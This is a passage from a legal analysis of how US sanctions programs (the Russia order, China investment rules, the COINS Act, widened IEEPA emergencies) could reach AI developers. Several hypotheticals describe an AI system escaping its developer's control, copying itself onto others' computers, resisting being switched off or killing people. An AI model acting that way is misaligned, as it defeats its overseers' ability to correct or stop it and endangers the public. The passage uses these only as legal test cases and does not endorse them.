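A serious argument on the other side starts from the right to life. The foreign aid law's definition of "gross violations" ends by covering other "flagrant" denials of the right to life, liberty or the security of person. The order's own term is broader and undefined. Human rights courts have also found violations where nobody intended harm. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people in a nearby slum. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew about the danger and did too little. A developer that knowingly runs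 a system it may be unable to control seems to be doing something similar, and to far more people.

This argument shows that carelessness can violate human rights. But the people in the Turkish case had already died, and the court was judging a government, whose duty to protect people doesn't automatically extend to private companies. The European court's rulings don't bind the United States either. The argument is also too broad, because it would apply to coal companies, chemical plants and laboratories that study dangerous viruses, all of which expose people to some risk of death. Treasury would need a reason from outside the order to treat AI developers differently.

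An administration might try anyway, given how freely Treasury interpreted the order in the Brazilian case. But officials in that case could point to people they said Moraes had detained or silenced, and the developer in the loss-of-control case has no such victims. If its system escaped and killed people after the developer had ignored repeated warnings, Treasury could argue that the developer was responsible for a serious abuse, though sanctions would then punish the developer rather than prevent the harm.

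## Can the Russia program reach AI developers inside and outside Russia?

Under the Russia program, Treasury can sanction a Russian AI developer because it works in Russia's technology sector, or once did. Treasury doesn't have to show that there was a victim, a break-in or a stolen file. It can also sanction a developer in another country, most easily by showing that the developer supplied a Russian company on the SDN List. But the present administration probably wouldn't use these powers against many AI developers, because it spent the autumn of 2026 easing pressure on Moscow.

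### How a sector becomes sanctionable

*Executive Order 14024* (Biden, 2021) declared an emergency on 15 April 2021 over harmful foreign activities of the Russian government, including election interference, cyber attacks and the pursuit of dissidents abroad. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Specified Harmful Foreign Activities* (Federal Register, 2026) extends the emergency for a year beyond 15 April 2026.

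Some of the order's criteria concern conduct, such as hacking for the Russian government's benefit. Under the broadest criterion, Treasury or State can block any person solely because it finds them "to operate or have operated" in a named sector of the Russian economy. Biden named technology and defense in the order itself and let Treasury add other sectors.

| Date | Sectors opened to designation |
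|---|---|
| 15 April 2021 | Technology; defense and related materiel |
| 22 February 2022 | Financial services |
| 31 March 2022 | Aerospace; marine; electronics |
| 8 May 2022 | Accounting; trust and corporate formation services; management consulting |
| 15 September 2022 | Quantum computing |
| 24 February 2023 | Metals and mining |
| 19 May 2023 | Architecture; engineering; construction; manufacturing; transportation |
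| 10 January 2025 | Energy |

Even after a sector determination, officials must make a finding about each company before it is blocked, and they haven't blocked some obvious candidates. Yandex, which makes the YandexGPT models, plainly operates in Russia's technology sector but doesn't appear to be on the SDN List.

The program's regulations, OFAC's *31 CFR Part 587*, define neither "technology sector" nor "operate". The best guide is how OFAC has defined related sectors. For quantum computing, OFAC counts research, development, manufacturing, repair, sale and supply "in or involving the Russian Federation". A laboratory that has never sold anything would therefore count, and so might a foreign company that sells to Russian customers without an office there. The energy definition is broader because it includes the "provision or receipt" of goods, services or technology involving the sector,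 so even a customer could qualify. If OFAC read "technology sector" that way, it could list almost anyone who does business with a Russian software company.

### Russian companies on the list

Russia's best-known AI developer under blocking sanctions is Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models. Treasury blocked it in April 2022 because of its state ownership and its role in financial services, not because of its AI work. The blocking still covers that work, along with any subsidiary in which Sberbank owns at least half.

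Treasury has used the technology criterion mostly against lesser-known companies. It listed Atol, which develops payment technology, and two makers of banking software, Centre of Financial Technologies Group and Diasoft. Treasury's announcement describes their ordinary commercial products and cites their work in the technology sector as the ground for listing them. A 2024 OFAC notice gives the same ground, in a single sentence, for listing Nornickel Sfera, a Moscow company. Treasury does not have to explain in a published listing under this criterion what harm the company did.

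The program can also reach investors. In February 2024 the U.S. Treasury added five investment and venture capital funds to its sanctions list because they sought to finance advanced technology in Russia. Officials would see a fund that backed a Russian AI start-up in much the same way, even if the start-up had no military customer.

### How the order reaches other countries

The sector criterion applies to "any person", wherever that person lives. According to the Federal Register, Treasury listed Dragan Dragas, a Serbian in Serbia, for operating in Russia's technology sector. The notice's stated grounds don't include a Russian office, Russian citizenship or a sale to the army, so Treasury evidently believes that someone can operate in that sector from abroad.

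Officials have a more specific accusation against most foreign suppliers, though. In January 2023, Treasury listed Spacety China, a satellite company in Changsha, for supplying radar images of places in Ukraine to Terra Tech, a Russian reseller of satellite imagery. Treasury said the images were meant to help the Wagner mercenary group fight there. It cited the support criterion, which covers goods and services provided to a blocked person, as the same criterion does in the cyber and weapons orders. Treasury also listed Spacety's Luxembourg subsidiary because Spacety owned it.

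Treasury listed Terra Tech on the same day as Spacety, for operating in the technology sector. Terra Tech was therefore not yet on the SDN List when Spacety sold it the images. A foreign AI developer can't assume that a customer is safe because it isn't on the list. Together, the two criteria let Treasury list a Russian company merely for its sector and then target any foreign supplier of that company.

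OFAC confirms in its guidance that companies outside the United States risk sanctions if they provide goods, services or other support to Russia's military-industrial complex. In October 2024, Treasury listed Xiamen Limbach, a Chinese company that made engines for Russia's Garpiya attack drones. The order covers technological support as well as physical goods, so it could also cover supplying a language model, though a model is a less obvious military product than an engine.

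The program can also reach AI developers through foreign banks. In December 2023 Biden amended the order so that Treasury could sanction foreign banks over significant transactions for people listed for working in certain sectors, including technology (Federal Register, 2023). Six months later the U.S. Treasury widened this to significant transactions involving anyone blocked under the 2021 order, and warned that "any service" to such a person could expose a bank. A freeze would have little effect on an AI developer with no American property, but losing its account at a bank in Dubai or Istanbul would affect it more.

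### A civilian laboratory in Moscow

Suppose a privately owned laboratory in Moscow trains a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in the world, for Russian hospitals and schools. It has no military contracts and has never broken into a computer or copied an American model.

Treasury could list the laboratory now, because the order requires only that it develop technology in Russia. Its managers might object that Biden declared the emergency over the Russian government's conduct, in which they have no part. The makers of Russia's banking software could have made the same objection. Treasury's answer in June 2024 was that Russia had reoriented its whole economy to support the war, so a company's civilian label no longer meant much. That reasoning is fair for a general-purpose model, which could schedule drone production as easily as surgeries, but less fair for a company whose product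 is useful only to schools.

This makes the Russia program the easiest way to sanction a Russian developer in any of the five test cases. In the loss-of-control case, the cyber and human rights orders don't reach the developer because nobody has yet been harmed. If the developer were in Moscow, Treasury could block it because of the sector it works in, without having to cite the danger.

The drawback of listing a developer for its sector is that the developer can't remove the ground for its listing by making its model safer, or even by leaving Russia, since the order also covers people who "have operated" there. Officials could tell the laboratory privately what they wanted and take it off the list once it complied, but they would be relying on a promise that isn't in the published criterion.

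A freeze might also achieve little. US export controls already bar the laboratory from buying advanced American chips, and a Moscow company in 2026 is unlikely to keep much money in the United States. Sanctions would mainly affect its foreign suppliers and banks. If it trained its model on rented computers in Kazakhstan, for example, the threat of sanctions on the company renting them out might hinder it more than the freeze.

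Many Russian programmers emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some have founded AI companies elsewhere. Read literally, the words "have operated" would let Treasury block those founders for jobs in Russia they gave up years ago. That would be perverse, and officials presumably don't intend it, but the criterion makes no exception for people who have left.

### A foreign laboratory with a drone maker as a customer

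Suppose the laboratory is instead in a third country, such as the United Arab Emirates, and sells access to its model to a Russian drone maker, which uses the model to write navigation software.

If the drone maker is on the SDN List under the Russia order, the laboratory can be sanctioned just for selling the access, like a developer that serves a listed hacking group or weapons institute. The navigation software would only strengthen the case.

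If the drone maker isn't listed, Treasury could list it for working in the defense or technology sector and list the laboratory on the same day, as it did with Terra Tech and Spacety. Treasury could also list the laboratory on a separate ground, by arguing that it had supported activities that undermine Ukraine's security or territorial integrity for the Russian government's benefit. Officials would want evidence that the drones went to the army before making that argument.

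It would be quite reasonable to call the laboratory itself a participant in Russia's defense sector if its engineers had adapted the model to recognise tanks in drone footage. That would be harder to justify if the laboratory had only opened an account for a customer who filled in an online form.

Drone makers can also buy through resellers, as Wagner did to get satellite images, and as under the weapons order, a developer can be sanctioned even if it didn't know who the real customer was. But officials would probably consider how much the developer helped. They would have good reason to sanction a large laboratory for months of custom work for a weapons manufacturer, but little reason to do so over a few hundred dollars' worth of questions asked through a standard account.

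### What the October waivers changed

Congress tried to toughen the sanctions on Russia in 2026. PortNews' *Trump waives new US Russia sanctions, delaying shadow-fleet vessel review* reports that the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act passed the Senate 86 to 11 and the House 262 to 159. Trump signed it on 18 September. The act requires the President to review possible targets within 30 days and every 180 days after that, and to sanction those who meet its criteria. He can waive these duties if he certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest.

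He issued the waivers on 16 October, two days before the deadline. According to Mondaq, they cover nearly all the Russia measures, including sanctions on officials and their supporters, banks and state-owned companies, but don't affect sanctions under earlier executive orders. The 2021 order and the listings under it therefore remain in force.

In July FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favoured the bill, explained that the older sanctions rested almost entirely on executive orders that the President could revoke at will. It said one section of the bill would lock them in place, but Trump waived that section too, according to *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia*, an American news report copied by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. The White House said that enforcing the new sanctions would impede peace talks between Russia and Ukraine.

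OFAC has also loosened the existing sanctions. On 9 October it issued a licence allowing trade in Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, even with companies on the SDN List if they are listed only under the Russia program, according to Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026). It has repeatedly extended a licence that lets the oil company Lukoil negotiate the sale of its foreign business, most recently to 19 December 2026, according to Vedomosti's *США снова продлили лицензию для продажи зарубежных активов «Лукойла»* (2026). In June it removed seven Russians, two ships and several Turkish companies from its lists, according to BlackSeaNews' *США виключили з санкцйного списку сімох росіян і два судна*. The European Union, by contrast, added 101 entities to its Russia asset-freeze list on 16 November, according to Steptoe.

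### Does the legal reach still matter?

One could conclude that the order matters little to AI developers at the moment. An administration that wants a peace agreement and Russian diesel has little reason to sanction a Moscow laboratory that builds models for hospitals. The third-country laboratory is a likelier target because it helps a weapons maker, but listing it could also complicate the peace talks.

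The order still affects companies already listed. Sberbank remains blocked, and foreign companies that deal with it are still at risk. In June 2026 OFAC updated guidance that warns non-US companies about dealing with anyone blocked under the order.

For everyone else, the risk is mostly in the future. The order sets no time limit on past conduct, so a sale to a Russian drone maker in 2026 could justify a listing in 2029, under a different President or after the talks have failed. That doesn't show how likely a listing is, but a careful bank or investor would take the possibility into account. A developer short of money might not, and the order does little to deter such a developer while officials are visibly relaxing it.

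### No such order for China

As of December 2026, no comparable order appears to expose a Chinese company to blocking merely for working in technology. The nearest equivalent is a criterion for China's surveillance-technology sector, which leads to a ban on American investment rather than an asset freeze.

A likely reason for this is the size of China's technology industry and the number of American companies that depend on it. Even the possibility of blocking any Chinese technology company could alarm American manufacturers and their banks, and China could do far more damage by retaliating than Cuba could. The US still uses sector criteria against other countries. Treasury opened Iran's technology sector to blocking in August 2026 and Cuba's in November. In October, State sanctioned a Cuban state-owned bank, Banco Internacional de Comercio, for operating in Cuba's financial services sector,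 according to Mondaq.

A Shanghai developer that opened an office in Moscow would meet a criterion for blocking as soon as it began work there. If it stayed in Shanghai and sold only to Chinese customers, Treasury would need another ground for blocking it, such as hacking, theft or having a customer on the SDN List.

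## What can the China military and investment programs do to an AI developer?

The programs on China's military companies and on American investment in Chinese technology restrict what Americans may buy or finance. They can make it harder for a Chinese AI developer to raise money, but they would have very little effect on a developer that doesn't want American investors. They don't freeze a developer's property, close its bank accounts or stop an American cloud provider from serving it.

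### A ban on trading in securities

President Trump issued Executive Order 13959 on 12 November 2020, declaring an emergency over American investment in Chinese military companies. The order banned Americans from trading the securities of companies the Pentagon had designated under a 1999 law, according to LexBlog's *Biden EO Bans Chinese Military Companies Securities Trading* (2021). In June 2021, after courts had blocked two of those designations, President Biden signed Executive Order 14032, which replaced the Pentagon's list with one that Treasury controls.

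*Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (Federal Register, 2021) rewrote the criteria to let Treasury list anyone it finds "to operate or have operated" in China's defense sector or its surveillance technology sector. Treasury can also list the owners of such a company and the companies it controls. Biden widened the emergency to cover Chinese surveillance technology that is used abroad, or that helps the authorities repress people or seriously abuse human rights. But Treasury can list a company without showing that its products were used in either way.

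OFAC maintains the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List). The only legal effect of a listing is that Americans may not buy or sell the company's publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to track them. The ban begins 60 days after the listing, and investors have a year from the listing to sell what they hold. After that, they may keep their holdings but need a licence to sell them.

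The order does not stop Americans from buying a listed company's products, renting servers to it or working for it. It also does not authorize sanctions on those who support a listed company, so a foreign supplier takes no legal risk under the order by dealing with one. OFAC does not apply its 50 percent ownership rule here, so the order does not cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless Treasury names them too.

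Biden's annex names the camera maker Hikvision, the server maker Inspur, and Huawei, which develops the Pangu AI models. Huawei has no publicly traded shares, but the annex also names Proven Glory Capital and Proven Honour Capital, two companies through which it sold bonds. The ban can therefore affect a privately owned developer if it has borrowed on public markets.

Treasury listed SenseTime on 10 December 2021, during the company's initial public offering in Hong Kong. Treasury's stated reason was that SenseTime owned a company in the surveillance technology sector. It said this subsidiary had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity and focused particularly on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusations. Six days later Treasury listed eight more technology companies, including the facial recognition developers Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu,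 and accused them of supporting the biometric surveillance of ethnic and religious minorities.

No company known mainly for large language models appears to have joined them since. In March 2026, Just Security recommended adding the three developers that Anthropic had accused of distillation. It argued that officials could connect them to the defense sector through the Chinese army's purchases of commercial AI and "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. That argument would be sound against a developer that builds targeting software for the army, but much weaker if the army had merely downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer might not have done any defense work.

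The list depends on the 2020 emergency, which Trump extended for one year in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so the emergency needed another renewal by 12 November 2026. He probably renewed it, since presidents have done so every year, though he had also just extended a trade truce with China.

### The Pentagon's own list

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. Unlike Treasury's list, it doesn't depend on IEEPA or on any emergency, and Americans may trade the shares of the companies on it. To be listed, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must either have ties to the Chinese armed forces or contribute to military-civil fusion.

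A listing mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 the restriction also covers their goods and services bought through other suppliers. An American contractor that had built a listed developer's model into a product for the armed forces might then have to remove the model.

In January 2025 the Pentagon added SenseTime and Tencent, which develops the Hunyuan models, to its list and removed Megvii, which stayed on Treasury's list. Just Security reports that members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a revised list that included Alibaba and Baidu, both major AI developers, and withdrew it the same day. The Pentagon has to update the list every year, so a contractor should check the latest edition before relying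 on these names.

### What an American investor may not do

Treasury's outbound investment program does not rely on a list of companies. It started with Executive Order 14105, in which Biden declared an emergency on 9 August 2023 over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. In August 2026, Trump extended the emergency for another year. His notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), warns that these countries can exploit American investments, including the "intangible benefits" that accompany the money and help companies succeed. For example, an experienced investor may give a start-up useful contacts and advice as well as cash.

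So far the government has used this emergency only to regulate investment, though a later President might try to base a blocking order on it. The order declaring the emergency named three sectors (semiconductors, quantum technology and AI), and Treasury's regulations took effect on 2 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

The current regulations divide investments in Chinese AI developers into three groups:

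- An American may not invest if the developer's system is meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
- An American may invest but must notify Treasury within 30 days if the system has certain other uses, such as controlling robots, or took more than 10²³ operations to train.
- Other investments are outside the program.

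Besides share purchases, the rules cover loans that convert into shares and money spent on setting up a new business in China, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) explains that the rules apply to US citizens wherever they live. An American partner at a Hong Kong fund therefore can't knowingly direct the fund into a prohibited deal, even if none of the money is American.

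The outbound investment rules apply automatically to private deals but mostly exempt publicly traded shares. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and an American can buy them there even if the same investor couldn't legally have joined a private funding round. To stop this, Treasury would have to put MiniMax on the NS-CMIC List, because the ban on trading securities covers only companies that Treasury has named.

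Nobody approves deals in advance, so investors must find out for themselves what a developer's system is for and how much computing went into it, which a Chinese start-up may be reluctant to tell them. Treasury had received only about 100 notifications by autumn 2026. That July it imposed its first penalty, fining an American company $200,000 for failing to report its subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to the Texas television station KSAT.

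### The 2025 law and the proposed ban

Congress wrote the investment program into statute on 18 December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act). The act gives Treasury its own power to prohibit investments and doesn't tie that power to an emergency, according to *Counsel Stack's* text of the new provision. Once Treasury issues regulations under the act, the investment limits should survive even if a President lets the 2023 emergency lapse. The act also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries of concern.

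The new regulations Treasury proposed on 22 October 2026 would prohibit Americans from making a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, regardless of its purpose or how much computing it needed. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes Treasury as saying that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can currently distinguish advanced models. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" only because Trump ordered agencies in September to use that term, and it would apply even to very ordinary software.

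Even a company that doesn't train models would count as a developer under the ban if it "enhances or extends the capability" of somebody else's model, for example by turning the model into an agent that books travel. The main exception is for companies that use an off-the-shelf model internally for non-commercial purposes. The ban would also apply to new investments in companies that Americans already partly own, unless the investors had made a binding commitment before the rule took effect, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026).

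Sources differ on how the proposal treats small investments. KSAT reports that the rule would apply only above $50,000. The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the $50,000 exception as covering notification only. If the latter is right, the exception wouldn't help AI investors, because the proposal moves every covered AI deal into the prohibited group.

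There is a good argument for a flat ban on US investment in Chinese AI developers. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, particularly if the developer distilled it from a stronger one, and a developer can sell a general-purpose model to the military after the investment is made. A flat ban is also easier to obey. But it would restrict a travel-booking start-up as much as a weapons laboratory, and the start-up might take money from Chinese investors instead.

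The existing rules remain in force for now. Comments on the proposal were due by 7 December 2026, and the act calls for final regulations by 13 March 2027, according to the National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026).

### Does the 2025 law authorise blocking?

The COINS Act has a separate part headed "Imposition of Sanctions", but it doesn't authorise asset freezes. The text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, gives the President all of his IEEPA powers, but only "to the extent necessary to prohibit" Americans from investing in a company or buying significant amounts of its shares or debt. Those powers include blocking assets, but freezing a laboratory's bank account isn't necessary to stop an American from investing in the laboratory. Another clause lets him use IEEPA's main powers "to carry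 out this section", so the same limit applies.

Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review* (2026) likewise describes this as a power to stop investment. Latham & Watkins adds that the President doesn't have to use it. Congress also stated that the section doesn't limit his authority to sanction foreign companies under other laws, so he can still impose blocking sanctions where another program provides for them.

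The target must be a Chinese person or company, or one under Chinese ownership or control. It must also have "knowingly engaged in significant operations" in China's defense or surveillance technology sector. As in PAIPA, "knowingly" includes cases where the company should have known. This test is harder to meet than the one in Biden's 2021 order, which doesn't mention knowledge or require the operations to be significant. But the President could name a private laboratory and bar Americans from investing in it, whereas the 2021 order covers only publicly traded securities.

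Like PAIPA, the act doesn't specify whether the President would first have to declare an emergency. He probably wouldn't, because the act cites the same two provisions of IEEPA as PAIPA, and the section would otherwise give him almost no new authority. Paul, Weiss, however, reads the section as confirming authority he already has. The question will matter little in practice as long as the 2020 and 2023 emergencies remain in force, because he could impose the same investment ban under either.

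The act may eventually lengthen Treasury's NS-CMIC List. By December 2027 the President must report on whether Chinese companies on several other government lists, including the Pentagon's list and the Entity List, also qualify for it. One candidate is Zhipu AI, a language model developer. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, according to Just Security. Zhipu has since listed its shares in Hong Kong, so a ban on Americans trading them would affect it directly.

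### A private laboratory with military customers

Suppose a laboratory in Chengdu adapts AI models for the Chinese army. Its founders and two Chinese funds own all the shares, and it has never issued bonds. It rents some computing power from an American cloud company and has a dollar account in Hong Kong.

| Measure | Would it cover the laboratory? | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CMIC List | Yes, because it works in the defense sector | Nothing, unless it issues traded shares or bonds |
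| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | Probably, if renting American servers counts as operating indirectly in the United States | The Pentagon couldn't buy from it |
| Current outbound rules | Yes, because its systems have a military use | Nothing; Americans already may not invest |
| Proposed outbound rules | Yes, like any Chinese AI developer | Nothing |
| Investment sanctions under the COINS Act | Yes, if its military work is significant | Very little; the sanctions would mostly repeat the existing ban |

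Even if the government used all five measures at once, the laboratory would keep its servers and its dollar account, though separate export controls might end its cloud contract. To block the laboratory, Treasury would have to use another program, and selling to the Chinese army isn't in itself a ground for blocking.

The measures may still have had an effect. They may be the reason the laboratory has no American shareholders, and it might have grown faster with American money and contacts. The measures could also matter later. If the laboratory needed more capital than its Chinese backers could provide, it could not turn to American venture funds, and being placed on the NS-CMIC List would keep American buyers out of any future share sale. But the measures do almost nothing to change what the laboratory is doing today.

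### Does the label do harm by itself?

Just Security argues that a listing matters beyond its legal effects. A laboratory that the government has formally called a military company can no longer easily present itself as purely commercial. Investors in other countries may stay away, universities may end joint research, and customers may choose another supplier. A bank might also treat the listing as a warning that blocking sanctions could follow.

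SenseTime's experience gives reason to doubt that a US investment ban keeps a developer from raising money. After the US sanctions listing in 2021, the company postponed its share sale, excluded American investors and completed the sale before the end of the same month. It raised about $740 million, close to what it had planned, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers. The sale shows that domestic money can quickly replace American money when the Chinese state wants a company to succeed, though it doesn't show how many foreign customers SenseTime lost in later years.

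The effect on reputation probably depends on who the laboratory's customers are. DeepSeek's models have users worldwide, and a military label might well persuade a German hospital or a Canadian bank to avoid them. Pressure on American users could grow too, because the Trump administration is reportedly considering requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models, according to Holland & Knight. The Chengdu laboratory has much less to lose, because its main customer, the Chinese army, already knows that it does military work and may view an American listing favorably.

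## Can an existing national emergency be widened to cover dangerous AI?

A President can probably widen an existing emergency to cover some dangerous AI developers, especially Chinese ones. IEEPA forbids using an old emergency against a new threat, but it doesn't define "new", and Presidents have been slow to admit that a threat is new. An emergency declared in 2023 treats China's progress in AI as a threat, and it could support an order blocking a Chinese laboratory. No existing emergency clearly covers the danger that a private company in a friendly country will lose control of its AI system.

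### The rule on new threats

Section 1701(b) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the President use IEEPA's powers only against a threat for which he has declared a national emergency. To deal with a "new threat", he must declare a new emergency over that threat.

Presidents had more freedom to reuse old emergencies under the 1917 law that IEEPA largely replaced. In 1968 President Johnson restricted American companies' investments abroad to protect the dollar, relying on an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 1701(b) is meant to prevent presidents from using an emergency declared over one threat to deal with a different one.

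How well an existing emergency covers new threats depends on how broadly the President described the original one. Almost any kind of hacking fits within "malicious cyber-enabled activities", so a President can respond to new kinds without a new declaration. He would have much less room to do this under an emergency about one country's missiles.

### Taking "additional steps"

To avoid declaring a new emergency, the President usually issues an order "taking additional steps" under an existing one. The President cites the earlier emergency, says the threat continues or has changed, adds new measures and reports to Congress.

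Some of these orders only add measures against the same threat, while others add a new subject, and a few explicitly "expand the scope" of the emergency. This practice dates back to at least January 1991, when President George H. W. Bush's 1990 emergency over Iraq was "expanded in scope" (Brennan Center, 2026).

Two emergencies show how far Presidents have taken this with technology.

| Date | Emergency | Order | What it added |
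|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Cyber (2015) | 13757 | Sanctions for tampering with information to interfere in elections |
| January 2021 | Cyber | 13984 | Identity checks and record-keeping by American cloud providers |
| June 2021 | Technology supply chain (2019) | 14034 | Reviews of apps controlled by foreign adversaries |
| October 2023 | Cyber | 14110 | Reports on foreign customers who train large AI models on American cloud services |
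| February 2024 | Technology supply chain | 14117 | Limits on giving certain countries access to Americans' bulk personal data |
| January 2025 | Cyber | 14144 | Sanctions criteria for ransomware and unauthorised access |

The 2016 and 2025 changes were fairly modest because the threat was much the same: hackers, including those who tamper with election records or demand ransoms. The 2021 cyber order, which Trump signed on his last full day in office, went further in a different direction. It required the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The rules would burden companies that had done nothing wrong, because hackers were renting their servers.

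Biden then used the cyber emergency to address AI. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told Congress he was responding to "developments in associated technologies". His order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own technical test, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and ran on a sufficiently powerful cluster of machines.

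This is the closest precedent for using an old emergency against dangerous AI, because the reporting duty depended on what a model might be able to do, even if nobody had broken into anything. But requiring a report is much milder than freezing assets, and Biden limited this part of the order to cyber risks. Elsewhere in the order, he described models that might evade human control or help novices make biological weapons, and he used that description to require reports from American developers under a different law, the Defense Production Act. His lawyers may have doubted that the cyber emergency covered those dangers.

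Commerce proposed rules in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have finished them. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Federal Register shows that in June 2025 he deleted several of the rules for software suppliers in Executive Order 14144, Biden's other extension of the cyber emergency, but kept its sanctions criteria.

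### From network equipment to personal data

Presidents have stretched the supply-chain emergency further. Trump declared it in Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, because foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in the information technology that Americans use. The order let the Commerce Department prohibit deals for technology from companies those adversaries controlled. Most people understood it as a measure against Huawei's network equipment.

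In August 2020 Trump used the same emergency to order a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and issued a similar order about the messaging app WeChat. Courts blocked both bans. Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 and replaced them with Executive Order 14034. That order lists factors for Commerce to consider when it reviews an app, such as whether the owner has ties to a foreign adversary's military or intelligence services.

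An app is fairly similar to a router, since both are technology that Americans use. Biden extended the emergency much further in the White House's *Executive Order 14117* (2024), which told the Attorney General to restrict transactions that could give countries of concern access to large amounts of Americans' health, financial and other sensitive data. An American data broker can sell records to a Chinese company without using any Chinese technology. The order was largely about what Americans sold to foreign adversaries, whereas the 2019 emergency was about what Americans bought from them.

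Biden seems to have recognised the difficulty. As well as announcing additional steps, he expanded the emergency's scope and made a new finding that these countries' efforts to get the data were an "unusual and extraordinary threat" originating abroad, which is the test IEEPA sets. The finding also mentioned AI, because a foreign government could use AI to pick out blackmail targets from the data, or use the data to build better AI.

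One could argue that this finding was in effect a new declaration. A sanctioned company could reply that the statute requires a declaration, and that expanding an old one isn't the same as making one. That objection seems rather technical if the President has described the new threat publicly and reported it to Congress. But a President willing to do all that could declare a new emergency instead, with less legal risk.

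### Has a court ever rejected an extension?

No court appears to have struck down an order because it relied on an old emergency to address a new threat. TikTok argued in 2020 that the ban on it didn't rest on a genuine emergency, but the judges who blocked the ban relied on other grounds.

Courts have mostly avoided the related question of whether a threat is serious enough to justify an emergency. *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that several courts have treated it as a political matter that judges can't decide. One of them, asked to review President Reagan's 1985 emergency over Nicaragua, said it lacked the resources and expertise to judge whether the country was enough of a threat.

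Despite this deference, a court might reject an order that goes far beyond the emergency it relies on. A judge can decide whether an order about laboratory accidents fits a declaration about hacking mainly by reading the two documents, whereas deciding whether Nicaragua endangered the United States would have meant second-guessing the President's foreign policy.

The 2025 tariff cases came close to testing this. In February 2025, Trump expanded his emergency at the Mexican border to cover China's failure to stop suppliers of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to a district court opinion published by FindLaw. He then used it to put tariffs on Chinese goods. That expansion, from the Mexican border to Chinese chemical companies, is at least as big as any in the table.

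The Court of International Trade set the tariffs aside in May 2025. It held, among other things, that the drug-related tariffs didn't "deal with" the declared threat, as section 1701 also requires, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. The Federal Circuit upheld the result in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) on the different ground that IEEPA didn't authorise these tariffs at all, and the Supreme Court later ruled on similar grounds. It therefore remains unsettled when a threat is new, but judges have shown that they will read IEEPA closely when a lot of money is at stake.

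Congress is unlikely to settle this question. Casey and colleagues note that it had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency before 2023. A bipartisan attempt to end the emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs deadlocked in the Senate in April 2025, according to WilmerHale.

### What the cyber and supply-chain emergencies could cover

The cyber emergency is the natural basis for an order about AI that can hack. The President could add a criterion for foreign developers that publish a model with strong hacking abilities and refuse to take precautions. That would close the gap in the current criteria, which require a break-in or an attempted one. He could cite the 2023 reporting rule as evidence that a model's capabilities already fall under this emergency.

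The extension would be legally defensible but open to challenge. Biden's rule was meant to help officials find hackers, whereas a freeze would punish a company that might have no connection to hackers. The developer would argue that the emergency concerns malicious activities, and that building a tool is not one. The President's answer would be stronger if officials could point to intrusions in which hackers had used similar models.

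This emergency could also cover part of the loss-of-control case. A system that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission is breaking into them, and it makes little difference to the victims whether a person told it to. An order aimed at developers that run such systems carelessly would stay fairly close to the threat the emergency was declared over. But a system that resists being switched off while staying on its developer's own servers isn't carrying out a cyber attack on anyone. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen is even further from hacking.

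The supply-chain emergency is better suited to keeping a foreign model out of the United States than to stopping its developer. For example, Commerce could prohibit an American company from buying access to a Chinese model that might leak the company's data. A President may also try to use the emergency against a whole company, as Trump did with his order against ByteDance. But the declared threat is to people and networks in the United States, so the emergency is a poor fit for a laboratory with no American users.

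Open-weight models raise a further problem because a ban on transactions applies only where there is a transaction. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025), by a Marine Corps lawyer, notes that people can use open-source software without one. For example, an American can download a free model without buying anything from the developer.

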